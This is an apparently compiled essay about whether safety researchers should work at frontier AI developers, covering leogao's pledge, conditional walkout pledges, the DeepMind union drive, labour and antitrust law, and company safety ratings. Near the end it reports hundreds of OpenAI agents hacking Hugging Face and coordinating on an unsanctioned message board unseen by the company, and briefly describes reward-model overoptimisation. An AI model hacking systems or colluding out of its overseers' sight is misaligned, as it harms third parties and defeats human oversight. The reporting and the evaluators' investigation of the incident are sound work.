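The argument also assumes that worried employees affect what a company does. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Worried staff may have pushed for the disclosure and the pause. But the victims could have revealed the attack anyway, and outsiders don't know who argued for what.

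There is better evidence that such employees at least start arguments. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their best internal models were safe to release. Its report drew on more than two dozen sources and said that the debate extended to whether to train new frontier models at all (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A company whose worried staff had all resigned would be less likely to have that debate.

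One critic objected that the selection argument compares staying only with doing nothing, when Ruth could put the same effort into campaigning against her employer. Which works better depends on how "far gone" the company is. The critic wanted a society-wide campaign like the one that discouraged nuclear power. The participant who had made the selection argument did not oppose regulation or public campaigns, only driving researchers who care about AI risk out of the field. To be worthwhile, Ruth's resignation would have to help such a campaign enough to make up for the caution her company lost.

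### Influence that depends on being there

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has argued that outsiders treat large companies as more unified than they are. The press office, the security team, the people who decide on policy positions and the engineers who train models have different jobs and may hardly talk to one another. An employee can learn which of these groups will listen. She might persuade the engineers to adopt a safer training method while the press office goes on issuing bland statements, but she might never have joined if she had judged the company by those statements.

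Others point out that a researcher at an organisation that falls short of the criteria could blow the whistle if she saw something dangerous, or later use her experience to get an influential job in government.

Critics reply that a company in a race will voluntarily adopt only improvements that require little sacrifice. Those improvements have to outweigh Ruth's work for the company and any respectability she lends it. The critics suggest that anyone planning to reform a company from inside first imagine quitting with regret, or staying but no longer pushing for change. If neither outcome would surprise them, the critics argue, they should doubt the plan.

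### Studying alignment on the most capable systems

Some people think safety researchers have to work at frontier developers because the systems are there. On this view, alignment depends on the details of how a system works and was trained, so researchers couldn't have made much progress before such systems existed. The participant who made the selection argument thought people who were also willing to do capabilities work would largely determine safety.

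This argument for access is stronger for unreleased models than for released ones, which anyone can study to some extent from outside. If employees are most afraid of models that the public can't use, somebody needs to examine those models before the company decides what to do with them. Outsiders can sometimes do this, since Anthropic has given a METR team access like an employee's, but few get such access.

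The same reasoning has led researchers to build more capable systems in order to study them. *What just happened?* describes how Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the effort to scale up OpenAI's language models. He justified it partly by saying that alignment research needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher there, recalled that after struggling to get the models to follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

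Amodei's argument may have been correct, and researchers did learn a great deal from the stronger models. But the argument sets no stopping point, because there will always be a more capable system that would be more informative to study.

### A pledge for safety staff

Someone who accepts the case for staying still has to decide which work to do. In 2026 leogao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a project-level pledge for safety staff. Signers would promise to:

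1. do no capabilities work;
2. take on a project, even one billed as safety, only after judging that it does more good than harm;
3. resist the pull of easier promotion and greater respect;
4. keep in touch with outside critics whose views on safety they respect.

leogao thought that some safety work at these companies did more good than harm, but that the average project was probably bad. Finding the good ones takes a lot of thought, and the pledge was meant to nudge people into doing it.

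According to leogao, the pledge would have ruled out directly improving RLHF, the training on human preferences that helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. It would also have ruled out training models to be "helpful, honest and harmless" and working on the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

leogao did study one way that RLHF fails. The method relies on a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. If training pushes too hard, the main model finds answers that score well with this predictor but that people don't actually like. leogao considered this research acceptable because it was about understanding the failure, rather than making RLHF work better in general.

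leogao had never formally taken the pledge but had followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI, turning down many opportunities to do the forbidden kinds of work. So it is possible to keep a job at a frontier developer on these terms. It may be harder for a new recruit. One OpenAI researcher who had refused harmful work from the first day there described the experience as unusual, because the culture was different then, the first manager was very relaxed, and the researcher already had a reputation in the field.

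Shortly after Coxon resigned, another writer suggested that employees openly refuse work they objected to morally and let the company decide whether to fire them. The writer argued that managers would then have to negotiate or publicly punish an employee for a moral objection. Several readers expected companies to avoid that choice by giving the person a harmless job with no influence. An employer might be quite happy to keep someone who refused capabilities work but did good safety research. *OpenAI employees* proposed that staff stay and quietly stop doing good work. Critics called this dishonest, unlike quitting, because colleagues would be relying on effort that the employee only pretended to make.

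### Work that is both safety and capabilities

The first rule in leogao's pledge requires signers to distinguish capabilities work from safety work. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that this distinction has lost most of its meaning, and his history includes examples from three companies.

Researchers at OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One of them, John Schulman, argued that the model would be more honest if it could look things up. His argument convinced several researchers who cared about alignment to work on it, including William Saunders, who later wrote the principles on high-risk decisions. Someone from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

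DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow as an advance in alignment, but Ngo thinks it was important for later developing Gemini, Google's main AI model. Anthropic's first paper described a general assistant that the company could train to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed, so Anthropic had to invent one, which became the predecessor of Claude.

Suppose Ruth had taken the pledge and OpenAI had asked her to join WebGPT in 2021. If she had recognised it as capabilities work, she couldn't have joined under the first rule. If she had believed Schulman's argument, she would have had to judge whether the project did more good than harm, and to judge that well she would have needed to foresee something like ChatGPT and the investment that followed. Few people did. But leogao was avoiding work on improving RLHF at around that time, so a cautious researcher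 could get some of these decisions right without predicting everything.

Signers today face a similar decision about automating alignment research. A model that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for capabilities research, so Ngo expects this automation to speed up AI much more than its supporters think.

People who agree that alignment work also advances capabilities draw opposite conclusions from it. The participant who favoured staying thought that future alignment techniques would also make models more capable, as RLHF had, so anyone who refused to help capabilities would contribute nothing to alignment. The critic who preferred outside campaigns accepted this, and wanted to slow down both so that society had more time to prepare. The two disagree about whether experience with advanced systems is worth the time it uses up. Irving, who has since left the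 AI companies for government, wrote that safety work inside them both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Who judges the project

Ruth would decide for herself whether each project passes leogao's second rule, and her judgment could be swayed if she likes the project or her manager is waiting for an answer. One reader worried that the pledge would give signers an extra motive to convince themselves that their work was harmless, because they would otherwise have to give it up.

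Another participant thought that refusing capabilities work was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a lot of good. This person proposed instead that signers take on a project only if it came close to the greatest good they could do, after subtracting any harm from faster capabilities. This is stricter than leogao's second rule, because a project that does only a little good would fail. But it drops the first rule, so a signer could do capabilities work if she thought the benefits were large enough.

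An example with invented points shows the danger. Ruth can either improve a training method or study how it fails. She estimates that improving it would do 30 points of good and 20 of harm, a net gain of 10, and that studying its failures would do 9 of good and 2 of harm, a net gain of 7. Under the greatest-impact test, she should improve the method, but leogao's ban rules that out, so she studies the failures.

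Now suppose Ruth is biased towards her own work, so that the true benefits are two-thirds of her estimates and the true harms are one and a half times as large. Improving the method then does 20 points of good and 30 of harm, a net loss of 10. Studying its failures does 6 of good and 3 of harm, a net gain of 3. Without the ban, her bias leads her to improve the method and do net harm. If her estimates had been accurate, the ban would have reduced the net good she did by 3 points.

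One participant preferred leogao's version for this reason, guessing that biased estimates had already made the community's overall impact negative. A flat ban corrects for this bias only crudely, and it works only if Ruth can recognise capabilities work.

Regular contact with outside critics might correct her judgement more precisely. They don't depend on her employer for their pay, and they can compare her reasons with those of other people who turned out to be wrong. But confidentiality rules may prevent her from describing an unreleased project in enough detail for them to assess it. She could also choose critics who usually agree with her. A pledge could require her to include at least one person who thinks she should resign.

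### Staying and speaking out

An employee can also keep her job and say publicly that she wishes governments would stop the whole industry. In 2025 two writers urged people to do this if they join AI companies to make them safer but would prefer an international ban on AGI. Such people can work on making the present race slightly less dangerous, which the writers called plan B, and still say that plan A, coordination not to build AGI, would be much better.

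They argued that politicians can't tell how many experts would support a ban if the experts inside the companies keep quiet. Each employee may also think that few colleagues agree. They didn't consider speaking out disloyal, since an employee who asks governments to stop every company isn't putting her own at a disadvantage. They wanted employees to press their companies to promise not to retaliate, and to tell the public if a company refused. They also wanted the wider safety community to admire employees who spoke out and distrust the motives of those who joined the companies and stayed silent.

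Ngo's account of events supports their worry about silence. As he understands it, Paul Christiano opposed scaling up OpenAI's language models as a way to help alignment research, but Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there. Many people therefore took Christiano's presence as a sign that OpenAI's strategy was sound. Ngo admits that he did no better when he worked there.

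The DeepMind safety researcher disagreed with the proposal. They thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce their own influence. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". They preferred an internal memo, which could change opinions without causing trouble in the press. They didn't expect a company to fire someone for a single remark, but thought it might stop letting that person give interviews.

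One critic answered that researchers should consider leaving a company, and explaining why, if it would silence them for saying in passing that the race was insane. The critic thought that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one company could make it easier for others to do so, and noted that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep his job. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026, hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, publicly wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

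The DeepMind researcher said it would be shocking if more than 50 employees across the companies asked governments to shut down every company, including their own. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), but it doesn't settle this because its request was much weaker than a ban. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so their employees took little risk by joining them.

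One OpenAI employee who replied to the two writers was happy to advance capabilities because the technology would help people, and would support only a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. Another employee opposed a ban or pause but thought it important that colleagues could argue for one. A third respondent thought that calling for a pause too early could use up political support that would be more valuable later, when there was better evidence of misalignment. The writers replied that an expert could say coordination would be better than racing, without demanding an immediate pause.

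One Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities came close to what the writers wanted. This person called the world's approach to AI development incredibly reckless and was about 70 per cent confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. They said so regularly inside the company with little social penalty. They believed their work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, though they counted the acceleration it caused as a harm. The employee would probably have quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies had felt the same way, but didn't believe that enough people elsewhere were making the decision like that.

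## Pledges that bind only when enough others sign

The Anthropic employee who would have quit if large fractions of the staff elsewhere agreed had, in effect, made a conditional promise. An engineer at OpenAI might privately have set the same condition, and each would have stayed because the other did. Organisers of a conditional pledge try to find such people and put them in touch before anyone has to give anything up.

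An engineer who walks out for three months loses three months' pay and perhaps her job. Everybody would benefit from a slower race to build AGI, but the race slows only if enough other engineers walk out too. A hundred engineers could therefore all agree that they ought to stop, yet all carry on working while they wait for the others.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract removes the risk of acting alone, because each person's promise to contribute binds only if the promises reach a stated threshold. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same rule and charge backers only when a project reaches its funding goal.

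Someone who expects the pledge to fail still has no reason to sign. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract. A sponsor promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the threshold isn't reached, so signers gain even if the pledge fails.

The next table uses invented figures. A halt would cost Ruth $100,000, she values having one at $150,000, and the sponsor offers a bonus of $1,000.

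| What the others do | Ruth doesn't sign | Ruth signs a plain assurance contract | Ruth signs Tabarrok's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few sign, even counting Ruth | 0 | 0 | +$1,000 |
| They are one signature short | 0 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Enough sign without her | +$150,000 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |

With the bonus, Ruth does better by signing in the first two rows. In the third, she would rather not sign and keep her pay while the others stop work. Signing is "dominant", meaning it is her best choice whatever the others do, only if the organisers need every eligible person, because then the third row can't happen. A pledge that needs 200 people out of several thousand doesn't meet that condition. The bonus would also attract people who expected the pledge to fail and wanted the $1,000.

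A pledge to stop work is harder to enforce than a pledge of money. Kickstarter can charge a backer's card, but nobody can force an engineer to stop work for three months, so each signer still has to choose to stop after the threshold is reached.

### How one person can prevent a walkout

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behaviour can depend on a single reluctant person. He imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot whatever anyone else does. Another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to someone who will join only after the other 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

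Suppose the person who needed to see one rioter before joining in now needs to see two. The first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds differ only in that one person's threshold, but a reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a vandal.

The absence of mass walkouts at AI companies is therefore weak evidence about how many employees would join one. A resignation like Coxon's might lead to dozens more or to none, depending on whether a few colleagues would follow one person out or would wait until two had left.

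An assurance contract can get the second crowd to act. If an organiser asked all 100 people to sign a promise that took effect at 100 signatures, each would be joining 99 others. Nobody in the square needs more than 99, so it would no longer matter who went first. In practice, an employer might find out who has signed, so some people will wait to see how many others sign before them. The cascade can then stall at the sign-up stage, though signing is much less risky than walking out.

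### A survey, then a pledge

The conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is an assurance contract for labour, which binds researchers only if enough others sign. The proposer took the idea partly from synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

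Under the pledge's draft wording, the halt of at least K months begins once at least N employees at each frontier developer have signed. The proposer did not specify N or K. The organisers would first survey employees at frontier developers, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, because it would ask identifiable people about intentions that could get them fired. The organisers would therefore need a partner such as a university.

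If enough people found some version acceptable, the organisers would build a secure website to collect the confidential signatures and show the public totals. A visitor might see 27 signers at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". The totals would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice, and would let signers see when the halt was near. Someone who left a company would have to withdraw the pledge they had made as its employee.

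Disguising which company each total belongs to protects signers, but it also makes the totals less effective at encouraging others to sign. For example, an engineer at DeepMind who would sign once 50 colleagues had done so can't tell which total is DeepMind's.

The proposer thought the project could help even if the halt never happened. A large number of signatures would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, because signers would have promised to make a sacrifice. The proposer thought a low number would help too, by showing that governments can't rely on the industry's own researchers to restrain it. But opponents of regulation could cite the same result as evidence that the people who know the technology best aren't worried. To rule out that reading, an organiser would have to publish the survey answers, including how many people agreed with the aim but feared for their jobs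 or visas.

### Why seven companies may be too many

The proposed condition requires N signers at each of seven companies. If each company independently has a 60 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven do is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. Cutting the list to five companies raises the chance to only about 8 per cent.

| Condition for the halt | Chance |
|---|---|
| All seven companies reach N | 3% |
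| All of five named companies reach N | 8% |
| Any five or more of the seven reach N | 42% |
| All seven reach N, but two have only a 10% chance each | 0.08% |

Letting any five of the seven companies trigger the halt helps far more than shortening the list, because no single company can then block it. The last row covers the case where staff at the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are much less able to sign.

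The companies' chances aren't independent, because a frightening accident could push up the number of signers at all of them in the same week. If all seven companies always moved together, the chance of a halt would be 60 per cent. An organiser might therefore do best to have the website ready beforehand and recruit hardest after an incident.

Using the same N for every organisation also means that a larger share of staff must sign at some than at others. By the LinkedIn headcounts that thezvi quoted, 100 people are 1.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff but less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's. A percentage of research staff would be fairer, but harder for outsiders to check.

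The any-five rule leaves two companies free to keep working, so it matters how far they are behind the leaders. A commenter on the proposal compared models' scores on the ECI, a capabilities index. In May 2026 the leading model scored 160 and Meta's best scored 155, while the leaders' scores were rising by about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Meta was four to five months behind. The commenter estimated that the companies they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The proposer agreed that the second-tier companies were close behind, and replied that the list of seven already included Meta and xAI.

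A shorter halt would depend less on rivals. If the leaders stopped for three months and a rival four and a half months behind carried on at its usual pace, the leaders would restart six weeks ahead. After a year's halt, they would be seven and a half months behind. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a careful project needs a long lead will object even to the short halt, unless the rivals are no more reckless than the leaders. The proposer mainly wanted to alarm the public and give governments a little more time to act, and three months might be enough for that.

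### Signing without the employer finding out

The organisers have to confirm that each signer works where they say they do, or pranksters and opponents could fill the list with false names. The organisers could send a code to each signer's work email address, but the employer may be able to read it. The proposer had no real solution and doubted that a work address could be authenticated without risk. A lawyer could instead check each payslip in person and keep no copy, which would leave the employer no electronic trace, but this would be slow for a thousand people in several countries. Somebody would still have to hold the list, and anyone who stole it would learn the names of the most discontented staff at seven companies.

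Immigration status makes exposure more dangerous for some signers than others. The proposer cited an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States had studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas would face the 60-day deadline if they lost their jobs. Under US immigration rules, H-1B workers don't lose their status merely by striking. The danger is being fired, so another employer's promise to sponsor them would help these signers more than a hardship fund.

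Researchers at Chinese companies may face consequences worse than losing a job. The proposer expected closer government scrutiny and noted that collective action of this kind has fewer precedents in China. The proposer also asked readers whether Western researchers would still sign if the organisers left out the Chinese companies. A survey could test this cheaply by showing half the respondents a pledge that covered seven companies and the other half a pledge that covered five.

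### More than a thousand signatures and no stoppage

Two months after the proposal appeared, employees at competing developers signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that society might need the option to gain time, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown.

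A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories included the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines and several of Anthropic's founders. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

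Almost a quarter of the signatories hid their names, even though most of them worked for companies that supported what they were signing. Many more would presumably want to hide their names if they were promising to stop work against their managers' wishes. The list gives an employer for each anonymous signatory, so organisers can show where people work without naming them.

The figures also allow a rough test of the seven-company condition. Although the statement asked nobody to give anything up, the four largest groups account for 1,116 of the signatures and all other employers combined for only 18. If the same people had signed the May pledge instead, the halt would have failed at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for any N above 18. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

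The signatories disagreed about stopping. Leo Gao, who had proposed the pledge for safety staff at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another OpenAI employee who signed did not favour stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. The 1,134 signatures are therefore not an estimate of how many people would walk out.

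Nate Soares criticised the wording as too soft, arguing that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not begin by praising its benefits for commuters. thezvi agreed that parts of the statement were ambiguous but thought the organisers were right to make them ambiguous, because this let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same text. An organiser of a conditional pledge can rely less on ambiguity, because "three months without capabilities work" means roughly the same thing to everyone, and people who aren't willing to do it won't sign.

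Coxon was among the employees who signed in July. He resigned from Anthropic about two months later, although the statement did not require him to.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) among DeepMind's British staff voted to seek union recognition, a form of collective action that would legally oblige management to negotiate with the union on behalf of staff. The CWU reported that 98 per cent of those voting were in favour. Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees as a whole. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) repeats the percentage but does not give the turnout, so 98 per cent could mean 49 people out of 50 or 490 out of 500.

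These employees worried more about military uses of AI than about AGI. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, and in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The employees wanted Google to restore the promise and to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would let Ruth keep a project-level pledge without risking her job each time she turned down a project.

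Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", and offered talks through Acas, a public body that mediates labour disputes (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reports that the company sent human resources staff but no senior leaders to the first meeting, on 1 July. A CWU officer called the meeting a waste of time and said the talks had stalled. DeepMind denied this and said the appropriate people had attended. Employees alleged that management had closed or rearranged internal chat channels and reprimanded people who tried to get round the restrictions.

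Another union, Prospect, gained access to Google's British offices in November. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Prospect could recruit there because a new law gave unions the right to enter workplaces. On 12 November the CWU and its partner, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would be covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

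In early December the staff were still waiting to vote. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, said the unions would represent 1,200 people and would win if more people voted yes than no. Supporters hoped that over half the office would take part. One earlier supporter, the researcher Sofia Liguori, had resigned over military contracts and published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from disparaging DeepMind. The company was considering amending that clause in existing contracts.

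A recognition ballot solves some problems that the May proposer couldn't. The law fixes the threshold, so nobody has to guess N. The arbitration committee's staff can compare a union's membership list with the employer's staff list in confidence and give each side only the totals. Employees can vote in secret. But the ballot covers one company in one country, and a vote for recognition doesn't commit anyone to stop work. The CWU's campaign included plans for research strikes, in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini, though Liguori told Steinhorn she wasn't saying a strike was close.

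Winning recognition might also give the staff less than they want. A British union that obtains recognition through the arbitration committee gains the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but the employer can refuse to discuss anything else. DeepMind's managers have made this argument, and the statute supports it. The unions would need some other source of pressure to win a right of moral refusal.

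### What the law protects when staff refuse

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven workers fired for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Complaints about other people's safety have weaker protection. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in a nursing home, because their complaint concerned the patients' care and not their own working conditions.

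By that reasoning, a company could probably fire engineers who stopped work only because its model might harm the public. They would have a better case if they also objected to something that affected them as employees, such as very long hours or a plan to automate their jobs. Even then, an employer can usually hire permanent replacements for strikers who want better terms. The Act does not protect supervisors and managers, who include many of the senior people a company would miss most.

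The May proposer suggested that signers might keep coming to work but do only safety projects. This is probably the riskiest kind of stoppage under American law, though it sounds like the mildest, because the Act generally doesn't protect employees who stay on the payroll while refusing part of their job. Ruth might be safer joining a complete walkout, and taking leave approved by her manager would be safer still.

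Other American laws help in narrow cases. A federal safety rule protects a worker who refuses a task because it poses a real danger of death or serious injury to her and there is no time to call an inspector. Someone who fears that AGI will kill everyone, herself included, would struggle to show that the danger was immediate. California bars employers from punishing an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. Training a more capable model is usually legal, so this law would mainly help an engineer whose managers told her to break a safety law or deceive a regulator.

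British law gives more weight to danger to the public. An employer can't fairly dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and the appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the public. An engineer who refused to restart a model that had been breaking into hospital computers might be able to rely on this protection. One who refused to help train next year's model probably couldn't, because the danger would not be imminent.

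A strike needs a different justification, because British unions are protected from being sued over a strike only if it concerns a trade dispute, mainly one about employment matters such as terms, conditions and duties. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block the transmission of a football final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the staff had first asked for a term in their contracts saying they didn't have to work on such broadcasts.

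The DeepMind employees' request for a right of moral refusal resembles the term that Denning described, so it may give them a firmer basis for a strike than their demand that Google cancel its military contracts. They could still lose, because a judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new contract term. A court would have to decide whether the dispute was really about their jobs.

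### Antitrust law and joint refusals

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The suit has little direct bearing on employees. It concerns an alleged agreement between competing companies, whereas employees who refuse to work are withholding their own labour. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour "is not a commodity", and later laws and rulings allow workers to refuse work together if they are pursuing their own interests and don't combine with employers. That exemption might not cover a stoppage over AGI, because its purpose would be mainly to protect the public. In 1982 the Supreme Court heard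 two cases about dockworkers who wouldn't handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In one, it held that the boycott was a labour dispute despite its political motive, which limited the courts' power to halt it. In the other, it held that the boycott broke labour law by harming neutral businesses.

Contractors have less protection than employees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers in private practice had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the local government paid them more. Freelance engineers who joined a stoppage wouldn't be fixing a price, but they couldn't assume the labour exemption covered them.

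The greater antitrust risk comes from executives who support the pledge. Amodei could sign "Pacing the Frontier" with little such risk because the signatories were petitioning the government, which American law broadly protects. If he and other chief executives signed a pledge to halt work at every company on the same day, a customer could argue that the companies had agreed to restrict their output and were using their staff as cover. Organisers of a conditional pledge could reduce this risk by refusing executives' signatures and by not arranging the dates of a halt with the companies.

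## Whether outsiders can tell which developers are adequate

An adequacy pledge needs somebody to decide which companies meet the criteria, whereas the organiser of a conditional pledge only has to count signatures. Ruth has to rely on that decision before she has worked at any of the companies. She can look up a company's grade in a public index, read the findings of evaluators who were given access by the company, or ask someone who works there.

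### Grades from public evidence

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
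|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

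The other two domains are risk assessment and current harms. Existential safety is the domain closest to Yudkowsky's criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI tie there at D+, and six of the nine companies fail. Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI therefore comes from other domains, such as governance and information sharing. For someone who cares mainly about whether a company could control an AGI, the index shows that no company is close to ready but is little help in choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

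The index also rewards companies for disclosure. It grades information sharing as a separate domain, and a company that discloses nothing gives the panel less evidence for the other grades. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. That may be true, and a low grade can mean either bad practices or undisclosed ones. But Ruth can't give a company credit for work she can't see, and the pressure to disclose seems to have had some effect. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the previous edition.

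eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. Other ratings measure something else again. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose, and its December 2025 edition gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI 14. IBM isn't among the leaders in the race to AGI, so its score says little about how it would behave if it were.

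### What evaluators learned inside

The best evidence of what the public misses comes from METR, the nonprofit whose staff worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, early accounts suggested that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety research groups, investigate on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked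 Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening. An applicant who had read only the early accounts might have blamed the incident on one faulty agent, and couldn't have known that hundreds had worked together without the company noticing.

METR compared what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and METR read a private version of the August edition along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought the company might have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

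According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could easily have thought the factor was well below 2.

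Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's later work to measure the speed-up itself. This took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

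Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

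Evaluators can also judge how well a company reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR disagreed with the argument, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later. For someone assessing alignment mindset, the weak argument matters more than the correct conclusion, because the company may have to rely on similar arguments about more dangerous models.

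### The company sets the terms

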